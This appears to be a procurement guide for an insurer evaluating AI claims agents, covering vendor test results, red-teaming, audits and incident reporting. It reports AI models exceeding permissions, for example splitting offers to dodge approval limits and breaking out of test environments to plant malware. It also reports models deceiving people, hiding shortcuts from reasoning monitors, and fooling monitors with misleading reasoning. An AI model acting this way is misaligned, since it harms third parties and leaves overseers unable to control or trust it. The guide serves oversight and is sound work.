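Monitoring a model's written reasoning only works if the reasoning mentions what the model is going to do. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally damaged the link between reasoning and behavior by applying a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and training rewards both equally.

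Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who measured shortcuts only by reading the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. Google cited this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

This was one accidental run, and Google caught it. It shows that a score based on a model's reasoning can improve while the behaviour becomes harder to see, and that this can happen without the trainers intending it. It doesn't show that other developers' models hide things. The insurer can therefore ask every bidder, "Did you count failures from what the agent did, or from what it wrote about its plans?" It can ask the developer, "Has any training rewarded or penalised the content of the model's reasoning?"

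Bidder A should be able to answer both questions. Bidder B can answer the scoring question well by counting split offers in the email log, which doesn't depend on anything the agent wrote. It will have to pass the training question to the model's supplier unless it fine-tuned the model itself. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, as a later section describes.

B should also check its own instructions. If an integrator tells its agent never to discuss internal limits, perhaps to keep them from claimants, the agent may also stop mentioning them in the notes its monitors read. Nobody has measured how often this happens in business products, but B could test for it by running the same claims with and without the instruction.

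### What a safety framework adds

Some bidders will attach a safety framework to their answer, which is a developer's policy for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. It typically sets out when the company will add safeguards or pause. It describes how the company intends to respond to test results, but usually contains few results.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%.

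The scores look bad partly because the standard is demanding. Aviation has had decades to develop its risk management, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. The researchers also graded what the companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. The frameworks have changed since 2025, and Anthropic, for example, lists updated thresholds in its August 2026 risk report.

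The details are more useful to a buyer than the ranking. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development, and it often wasn't clear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Measures against loss of control, which are the most relevant to an agent that works around restrictions, were "vastly underdeveloped", and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

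Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on whether a new model crosses one of its risk thresholds, then ultimately decides based on "vibes". Mowshowitz still thinks most of these decisions are good, and tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is low.

A framework is therefore weak evidence about a claims agent. Its thresholds concern catastrophes, and split car claims would not reach one, however many there were. But it also contains promises, and a buyer can check whether the company kept them. The insurer could pick one commitment, such as a test required before each release, and ask for the dated record of that test for the model in the product. It could also ask for a list of changes to the framework since the previous model. If nobody can say what a record of the commitment would look like, the insurer has learned that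 the commitment is too vague to check.

Bidder B probably won't have its own framework, and that shouldn't count against it. The state laws that require large developers to publish frameworks, covered in a later section, aren't meant for companies like B.

### What EU law gives an integrator

B may have a legal right to some information from its developer. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build a model into their own AI systems. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market.

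The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements for integration, and the type and origin of its training data. The list doesn't include misbehaviour test results. Developers of the most powerful models must write up their evaluation results in a separate file, but that file is for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, who can request it.

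So a developer could comply fully and still send B nothing about deception or exceeded permissions. B can argue for more, because a tendency to get around approval limits is surely one of a model's limitations. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice have also promised to respond to integrators' requests for further information needed to understand a model, normally within 14 days. Trade secrets remain protected, so B may get only part of what it asks for.

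None of this gives the insurer a direct right, because the developer's duty is to B. The insurer can ask B for a copy of the document, or for permission to read it if the developer's terms restrict sharing. If B sells only in the United States, it may not be able to rely on the Act, but a developer that also sells in Europe should have the document ready.

Bidder C's position is weaker because the Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from this duty, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. C may have only the notes that the publisher posted with the weights.

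### What an integrator should send

A good answer from vendor B includes test results for the claims agent as the insurer would run it and a link to the developer's system card with the relevant pages marked. The system card covers behaviours that B wouldn't have thought to test and lacks the resources to test as thoroughly, while B's own results cover what B added to the developer's model.

A product can behave better or worse than the model it uses. A model that often tries to exceed its permissions may be harmless in a product whose email tool blocks those attempts. A well-behaved model may do worse if it is told to clear the queue by six o'clock. B can measure the effect of that instruction by removing it and running the same claims again.

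In an invented reply, B writes: "We tested version 3.4 in October on 40 claims above the limit where no reviewer replied, with five runs each. The agent got around the limit in 58 of 200 runs. The approval check applied to each email separately, so we changed it to apply to the claim's total. On 40 new claims, the agent got around the limit in 3 of 200 runs, each time by asking another agent to send the offer. We haven't fixed that yet. The developer's results on exceeding permissions are attached. We asked them about training on the model's reasoning and have had no reply."

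The reply is good even though B admits to an unfixed fault and an unanswered question. The insurer can see that the original failure rate was 29% in the cases that matter, what B did about it, and that the repair worked on claims B hadn't used before. It can also see that it should stop the claims agent from passing offers to other agents until B has dealt with the problem.

Just a link to the system card would be a stock answer, since any vendor building on that model could send the same link. Bidder A's own card would be no better by itself.

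### A one-page request

The insurer could send all three bidders the following page, with a confidentiality agreement.

**Request for evaluation results: claims agent**

1. **What you tested.** Give the product version, the model and its version, the date of the tests, and any fine-tuning you have done.
2. **Results.** Send your latest results for (a) deception, (b) gaming a target or grader, (c) exceeding permissions and (d) acting against instructions. For each, please state:
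   - the number of tasks, and how many gave the agent a reason to misbehave
   - the number of runs and the number of failures
   - who or what scored them, and how often the scorer misses a failure
   - whether safeguards were on or off
   - the result for the previous version or model
3. **Examples.** Attach three sample tasks and the log of one failure, with the fix and the retest.
4. **Our case.** Offers above $5,000 need an adjuster's approval. What does the agent do when nobody replies before its deadline? If you haven't tested this, please say so.
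5. **Awareness of testing.** In how many runs did the model mention that it might be in a test? What did it think the test was for? What was the failure rate in the other runs?
6. **Real use.** How often did the same failures occur with customers in the last three months, and how did you look for them?
7. **Reasoning.** Did you count failures from the agent's actions or from its written reasoning? Has any training rewarded or penalised the content of that reasoning?
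8. **The developer's documents.** If another company trained the model, link to its system card and mark the relevant pages. Attach any documentation it gave you under the EU AI Act, if you may share it. If it has a safety framework, name one test the framework requires and send the record for this model.
9. **Gaps.** For anything missing, tell us whether you haven't tested it, don't have the information, or can't share it.

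Spreadsheets and bug tickets are fine. You won't lose marks for a failure that you found, fixed and retested.

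## Asking for access to test the system

Everything bidders send in response to that page will be their own account of tests they designed, ran and scored. The insurer can check that account by reading a full report, by running its own claims through the product, or by relying on someone who has had more access than a customer can get. Deeper access reveals more, but it costs more and vendors refuse it more often.

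| Access | What it can reveal | Cost to the buyer | Why a vendor might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a red-team report | What the testers tried, what failed, what changed | Half a day | The report describes weaknesses, some of them still open |
| Questioning its authors | How long they had, what was off limits, what they suspected but couldn't confirm | An hour's call | Testers may speak too freely, or may work for another firm |
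| Running the buyer's own tests on the live product | How the agent handles the buyer's rules and settings | A week or two of staff time, plus usage fees | Extra load, tests that look like attacks, terms set by the developer |
| Hiring an outside tester | Faults the buyer's staff wouldn't know to look for | Specialist fees and several weeks | Trade secrets, and findings that could reach competitors |
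| Non-public access for an independent auditor | Training, internal monitoring, and whether the public account is fair | Out of reach for nearly any single buyer | This is the most sensitive material the company has |

The costs are rough guesses for a product like the claims agent. For that purchase, the insurer should read the report, speak to the people who wrote it and run its own tests during the pilot. An outside tester becomes worth the money if the agent will pay claims without approval. The insurer can't realistically commission an independent audit of a developer, but it can read existing ones.

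### What a red-team report is worth

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) drew eight lessons from this work and recommended starting with a harm that could occur in real use, then working backwards to its possible causes. A red team for the claims agent would start with an unapproved offer reaching a claimant, then look for every way that could happen, including through a split payment.

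They also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A benchmark measures kinds of harm that somebody has already defined, whereas a red team can look for new ones. The insurer therefore needs both a red-team report and the failure rates it asked for in its one-page request. A report with 11 findings doesn't show how often any of them would occur.

A buyer with no AI researchers may still be able to run useful tests. Simple tests written by hand often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, which typically require full access to the model.

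The Microsoft team's account of its own work isn't quite about alignment. Microsoft sorts the team's findings into security problems, such as stolen data, and safety problems, by which it means illegal or harmful content. The team imitates both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, so it could come across a split payment. But a vendor could hand over a long, honest report about hate speech and data theft that doesn't cover approval limits at all, so the insurer should read the page on scope first.

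The term "red-teaming" doesn't guarantee much either. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, point out that it isn't a well-defined practice and can refer to any procedure that might uncover harmful capabilities. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, complain that current efforts focus on individual models and overlook how they interact with users and other software. They want companies to track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it, and check that the fix hasn't caused a new one. They write that without this follow-up, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

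A company can end up there without any bad faith. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. A red-team report can therefore be thorough and contain no fixes at all, because the evidence of what happened next is in another team's records. The insurer should ask for those records too:

"For each finding in this report, what did you fix, when did you retest it, and what did you decide to leave?"

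A vendor that red-teams for show will have the report but probably not the list of what it did about each finding. Majumdar and colleagues accept that a company doesn't have to address every risk, so "we left this one because the email tool blocks it anyway" is a fair entry. A list of 11 findings all marked as fixed, with no retest dates, is more worrying.

The retest should include ordinary work as well as the original failure. If bidder B stopped split payments by blocking every email about a claim above $5,000, its system would pass a retest of the original failure alone, but it would also block offers that an adjuster had approved.

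### Questioning the authors

A red-team report covers what the testers found in the time they had, and readers often can't tell how much time that was. On a call, the insurer can ask how many days the testers spent, who chose the scope, what they weren't allowed to touch, and what they would try with another week. It can also ask which finding the product team disagreed with. If the testers had three days and no access to the email tool, the lack of findings about email isn't evidence that the tool is safe.

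Some vendors will refuse because the testers work for an outside firm and have signed a confidentiality agreement. The vendor can release them from it for an hour. Others worry that a tester will make a careless remark, so their lawyer can join the call. At a small vendor, the only person who tested the agent may be the one who built it. That is normal in a company of five, but the insurer should then put more effort into its own tests.

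### Testing the product as deployed

The GSA clause gives federal agencies a testing right that the insurer could copy. Zava explains that under paragraph (j), an agency may run automated benchmarks of its choosing on the product its staff use, with their settings. The contractor must make its best efforts to provide whatever access the agency needs. Will reports that the government may also suspend use of the LLM at any time, so an agency can do so as soon as it gets a bad result. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance issues.

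Pullin and colleagues explain that the June draft also let the government test without warning and required it to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited bias as grounds for action against the contractor. The insurer should keep its test cases private too. Surprise tests are harder to justify between private companies because 300 unexpected claims could slow the product down for B's other customers. The insurer could announce the time a day ahead without disclosing the cases.

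A private buyer should ask for something more definite than "best efforts". It might specify two test accounts with the same settings as its staff's accounts, and access to the logs within a day of each test. The federal right is for automated assessments, so if the insurer wants an experienced adjuster to spend an afternoon working through difficult claims by hand, it should specify that too.

A bidder may instead offer a separate model endpoint, an address where the insurer's software can send requests straight to the model. This is easier for the bidder to arrange, but it doesn't test the product, because the endpoint has no email tool, no approval check and none of B's instructions. If the insurer describes an $8,000 claim with no adjuster available, the model can only write about what it would do. It will probably write that it would wait, but the deployed agent may not, because it has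 a deadline and a working email account.

Zava makes the same objection and suggests trying out the testing route during the pilot. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a weakness in a bare model may not carry over to the finished product, and that testers who ignore the product's other components, such as filters and databases, are likely to miss faults in them. A demonstration copy of the whole product is much better than an endpoint, but it can still mislead the insurer if its approval settings differ from the ones staff will use.

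Tests on a live product can do real damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The insurer would make a similar mistake if its test emailed settlement offers to real policyholders.

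To avoid this, the insurer can replace what feeds into the system and what the system acts on, and leave the rest unchanged. It would need invented claimants, mailboxes under its own control, and an empty payment account. Before the first run, somebody should confirm that the agent can't reach anything else. The invented claimants should have ordinary names and untidy files, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

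The insurer should also keep its cases and scoring method in its own files. Zava mentions that OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, a tool for running tests, to shut down on 30 November 2026. A buyer that had built its tests there would have had to rebuild them before testing anything else.

Bidder C may be the easiest of the three to test. It runs the model on its own machines, so it could set up a full copy of the product for the insurer without asking another company. If C refuses, the insurer should want a good explanation.

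### Terms of use that can forbid a test

An ordinary test can breach a vendor's standard terms without anyone intending it. Before the pilot, the insurer's lawyer should look for terms that forbid customers to:

- probe the service for vulnerabilities or try to get around its safeguards
- use it through automated scripts, or above a set number of requests
- reverse-engineer it, which a vendor might interpret as including systematic tests
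- publish or share measurements of its performance

Vendors have decent reasons for most of these terms. To a vendor, a customer who sends 300 strange claims in an hour looks much like an attacker, and an automatic system may suspend the account. If the insurer ran the test from its normal account, a suspension would lock out its adjusters as well as the testers.

Written permission prevents most of these problems. It should name the accounts, the dates and the kinds of test, and give a telephone number for someone at the vendor who can unblock an account. It should also state that the vendor won't treat the test as a breach, and specify who may see the results. The insurer might want to show them to its regulator, or to another insurer considering the same product.

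GSA's clause overrides conflicting terms of service, and the insurer can ask for a similar sentence in its contract with B. But B can't waive the terms of a developer that hasn't signed that contract. In its comments on the draft GSA clause, BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected that contractors can't "flow up" requirements to the developers of the models they use. An integrator may refuse access because it doesn't know whether its supplier would allow the test.

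B should ask its developer before the pilot which tests are allowed, and pass on the reply. If the developer forbids attempts to defeat its safeguards, the insurer can still run most of the tests it needs. For example, it can give an agent a claim and no adjuster, since that doesn't attack any safeguards.

Researchers face the same legal uncertainty on a larger scale. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that policymakers and developers create targeted safe harbours, which would protect people who test AI systems in good faith and follow established good practice. Until such rules exist, a private permission gives one customer the same protection.

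### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose B agrees, the insurer runs 300 claims through the agent, and nothing goes wrong. If the agent's true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of getting through all 300 without a failure is (1 − p)^300. At a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make this result even less likely, so the insurer can put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

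The insurer's 300-run test could still miss a fault that matters. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 runs, the chance of not seeing it in 300 is 0.999^300, or 74%. In an agent that handles 50,000 claims a year, that fault would occur about 50 times a year.

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing a failure in 30 runs | In 300 runs | In 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
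| 1 in 100 | 26% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

A fault that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many runs to find. The insurer could afford 3,000 runs if a program checked each run's email log for split offers, but not if an adjuster had to read every log.

The buyer can do much better by choosing which claims to test than by sampling at random. Suppose the agent misbehaves only when no adjuster replies before the deadline. This happens with 2% of claims, and the agent works around the limit in 5% of those, so it fails on one claim in 1,000 overall. A random sample of 300 claims would contain about six with a missing adjuster and would usually reveal no failures. But if the adjuster is missing in every test, 60 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

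A buyer's own test is best used to check for problems the buyer can anticipate. The insurer knows which rules it cares about, when its adjusters go home and which claims cause trouble, so it can recreate those situations with its own settings much better than the vendor can. The test is poor at ruling out faults that nobody has thought of, because 60 claims with a missing adjuster won't trigger a fault that depends on something else, such as a claimant who writes in Portuguese.

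Spelda and Stritecky borrow a more general argument against relying on tests from software engineering. Even a simple program can have too many possible paths to test, so any estimate of its reliability depends on an assumption about the errors in the untested ones. They conclude that a limited sample of a model's responses can't guarantee how it will behave on every future occasion. They're right, but to decide whether an agent may send offers below $5,000, the insurer needs only a rough idea of how often things go wrong and what that would cost, which is how it prices its own policies.

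A single failure is often more useful than a clean result. If the agent splits an offer once in 300 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.8%, which is too wide a range to be much use. But the insurer now knows that the fault exists and has the log to send to B.

### Hiring an outside tester

An outside tester is most useful when the buyer doesn't know what to suspect. Someone who has watched 20 agents fail will try things that a claims adjuster wouldn't think of. A vendor may also show a neutral firm material that it wouldn't show a customer, such as its full system prompt. The tester can then confirm to the buyer that the prompt contains a rule against split payments, without sharing the prompt itself.

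The fees are hard to justify for one mid-sized purchase, but B's other customers have the same worry, so several could share the cost of a general test and then each test their own limits. B shouldn't choose the tester alone, but if it fears that the tester also works for a competitor, the insurer can offer three firms and let B reject one.

A tester who depends on the vendor for future work has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit roles and industry jobs. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Finally, they call for an urgent search for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

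Some bidders will already have a report from an outside tester. The insurer should ask who chose the tester, who paid, and whether the vendor could edit the report or block its publication. The vendor will have paid for most of these reports. They can still be good, but they deserve more trust if the tester was free to publish unfavorable results.

### What an independent auditor can see

A customer can't answer some questions about a model from outside the company that trained it, such as whether the developer rewarded the wrong behaviour in training or how many alerts its staff ignored. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" here covers general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. The auditor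 would have deep, secure access to non-public information, including model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff.

Most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products. According to Brundage and colleagues, readers of that information can rarely tell exactly how the developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

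- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice. The auditor still depends heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company as a whole. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
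- AAL-3 goes further in both respects, but isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4 isn't feasible yet either. At this level, an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies or insure AI risks, which would benefit from more audits. The levels are still useful to a buyer. A bidder that describes its model as "independently audited" almost certainly means AAL-1 or lower, and at that level the auditor could not have ruled out that the company misled it.

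An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model or the software around it changes. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds. The insurer should at least check which version the auditor examined and when.

METR's reviews in 2026 show what a reviewer can do with different amounts of access. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version that METR expected Anthropic to reflect in the public text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally.

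The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is the most relevant to a buyer. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during the publication process.

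Reviewers of Anthropic's risk report made a best guess that the company was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

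The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a customer who read the public report carefully would have overestimated the monitoring, with no way of knowing it.

The overall rating of "low" shouldn't reassure the insurer much either, because a model too limited to cause a catastrophe can still split a car claim in two.

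METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was based on much deeper access, including a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Buyers should look for a similar disclosure in any outside review, because without one they can't tell whether information was removed.

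Preparing for an audit can also reveal problems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three of the four break-ins described earlier. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. This is the company's own account, but it is easier to believe because it is embarrassing.

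Few developers will arrange a new review for one customer, but the insurer can ask bidder A, or B's developer through B, which outsiders have seen non-public material about the model, what they saw, and whether the company could veto the result. Governments have far more bargaining power than an insurer, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that they require audits in their own purchasing, with stricter requirements for areas such as health and defence.

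Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Bidders B and C are integrators, so the requirement doesn't apply to them, and an audit of B's developer wouldn't cover the claims agent that B built. But if the insurer is still using B's product by then, it can ask B for whatever the developer releases from the audit, and check the date and the models covered.

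## Asking about past incidents and future reporting

The insurer's own tests will mostly end with the pilot, and an audit comes once a year at best. The claims agent will handle real claims every day, and some faults will appear only in that work. The insurer therefore also needs each bidder to describe past incidents and accept a duty to report new ones.

The insurer can use a vendor's account of past incidents as evidence when choosing between bidders, and can make reporting future incidents a contract term. Both depend on how hard the vendor looks for incidents, and a duty to report them does little if the vendor has no way of noticing them.

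### Why "we have had none" may mean that nobody is looking

A vendor can report only the incidents it finds. Suppose bidder C's agent has worked around customers' limits four times, and C reads a random 5% of its logs. The chance that C saw none of the four is 0.95^4, or 81%, so C would probably report a clean record in good faith. Bidder B, which searches every log for split payments, could have found all four and would then appear to have a worse record than C.

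Even a large developer can be in C's position. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company then began searching its own test transcripts on 23 July. By the next day it had found three break-ins by its models, the earliest from April. If a customer had asked on 20 July, Anthropic could have truthfully said it knew of none. The victims hadn't raised the alarm, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

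Instead of asking whether there have been incidents, the insurer could ask:

1. What did you monitor last quarter, and what did you leave out?
2. How many alerts came in, how many did somebody review, and how many did they dismiss?
3. What was your last near miss, and what stopped it?
4. What did you change afterwards, and when?

In a near miss, the agent tried something it shouldn't have, and a safeguard, a person or luck prevented the harm. Near misses should be more common than incidents, so a small vendor with a clean record may still have one to describe. Bidder B, for example, might describe a time when its agent addressed an offer to the wrong claimant and an adjuster noticed the name.

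Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) answers the first and last questions well. The company monitored its internal coding agents but paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time and generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from the others afterwards. It has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

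According to the same post, automated monitors had flagged faulty training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. A bidder that dismissed all 400 of its alerts may have a badly tuned monitor, or a tired engineer who closes every alert without checking it. The insurer can ask to see five of the dismissed alerts.

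### What the 2026 disclosures contain

As the previous section described, Anthropic found a fourth break-in in August. It published an assessment of all four on 9 September. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing malware on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so that it was available. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

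In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. In the September assessment, the company withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It instead blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

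Anthropic tested the first explanation by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic found no single root cause in the model's training.

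This answer is as substantive as a buyer could expect, with dates, a failure rate, a comparison with newer models, a correction and an admission of what the company still doesn't know. The company also reports that one set of new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly warn that models' invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. This is another reason to prefer a monitor that searches the email log to one that relies on the agent's explanation.

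The assessment is Anthropic's own account, though the company has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. It also concerns models that were told to carry out a cyberattack and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The insurer can learn more from the assessment about how the developer handles a failure than about how often a claims agent will split an offer.

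The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the test's scope, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

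AISI contained the incident within about an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. An agent that hadn't used Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. When a vendor describes a near miss this frankly, the insurer can follow up on the details.

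The least dramatic of the three disclosures is probably the most relevant to an office. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic had told the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic said the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases or submitting "anything destructive", but did not forbid submitting forms. The police said the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

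Haiku 4.5 is an ordinary commercial model, and businesses buy agents for work like filling in web forms. In a related test, Claude had instructions to fill in forms but stop before the last step. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Claude submitted several because it expected another confirmation page. A claims agent could easily make the same mistake with a settlement offer.

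Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Novaknown reports that Anthropic said it notified the police as soon as its technical review was complete, but the company had shut down the test the day it found the tip. It could have sent a short message that day with almost everything the police needed to remove a false statement from a murder file.

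Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases, including some in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company considered the cases much less severe than the break-ins and said their real-world impact was minimal. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, and gave less detail as a result. A vendor can reasonably do the same for its other customers, but it should provide the dates.

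| Incident | Happened | Found | Affected parties told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still out of reach on 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September |
| AISI's cybersecurity test | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | GitHub, before AISI's public report of 4 August |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

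In every case except AISI's, finding the incident took far longer than telling people about it.

### Defining an incident

When a contract's definition of an incident comes from a security policy, it will usually cover something like "unauthorised access to, or disclosure of, customer data". That definition works for a stolen laptop but works badly for agents, which can misbehave using access they were given and without taking any data.

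A contract that covered only the customer's data would not have required a report of any of these incidents. The Philadelphia website accepted tips from anyone, so the model didn't break in, and it took nothing. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and its agents never escaped their test environment or attacked AISI's own systems. The break-ins by Anthropic's models were security breaches for the organisations affected, but the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's customer data.

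| Event | Breach of the customer's data? | Misbehaviour by the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals claim files through a weak password | Yes | No |
| The claims agent sends two $4,000 offers to avoid approval | No | Yes, it exceeded its permissions |
| An agent records a telephone approval that never happened | No | Yes, it deceived a user |
| An agent submits a false statement to a police website | No | Yes, it deceived people and acted on an outside system |
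| An agent emails claim files to a stranger | Yes | Yes, if it had no permission to send them |

The insurer needs both definitions, because the first row matters too. For the second, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system does any of the following, whether or not anyone loses data or money:

- exceeds its permissions, including by splitting, renaming or delegating an action that a rule forbids
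- gives someone false information about what it has done, who it is or what authority it has
- acts on a system, an account or a person outside its task
- evades or disables monitoring or an approval step

The definition deliberately leaves out the reason for the behaviour. Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September, and AISI could not yet be certain when its agent understood that it was taking real-world action. If a contract covered only "intentional" or "misaligned" acts, a vendor could spend six weeks deciding whether to report one. The insurer mainly needs to know that a claimant has received an unapproved offer, and the vendor can explain the behaviour later.

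The second item also needs to be limited to false statements about the agent's own actions, identity or authority. These are rarer than ordinary factual errors, and more serious because staff rely on those statements to check everything else. An agent that reports "adjuster approved, 3:40 pm" when no adjuster did has created an incident, even if an adjuster would have approved the offer. Language models often get ordinary facts wrong, such as a policy's renewal date, and those errors belong in the accuracy figures rather than in formal notices.

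The fourth item covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. If an agent tries to switch off its log and a permission setting stops it, the insurer would want to hear about the attempt.

### Who has to tell whom, and how fast

Two state laws and the federal purchasing clause set deadlines for reporting incidents. They differ in what counts as a reportable incident, and none is designed to inform a private customer.

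| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
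| GSA clause, effective 19 October 2026 | A material violation of the clause | 72 hours | The agency's contracting officer |

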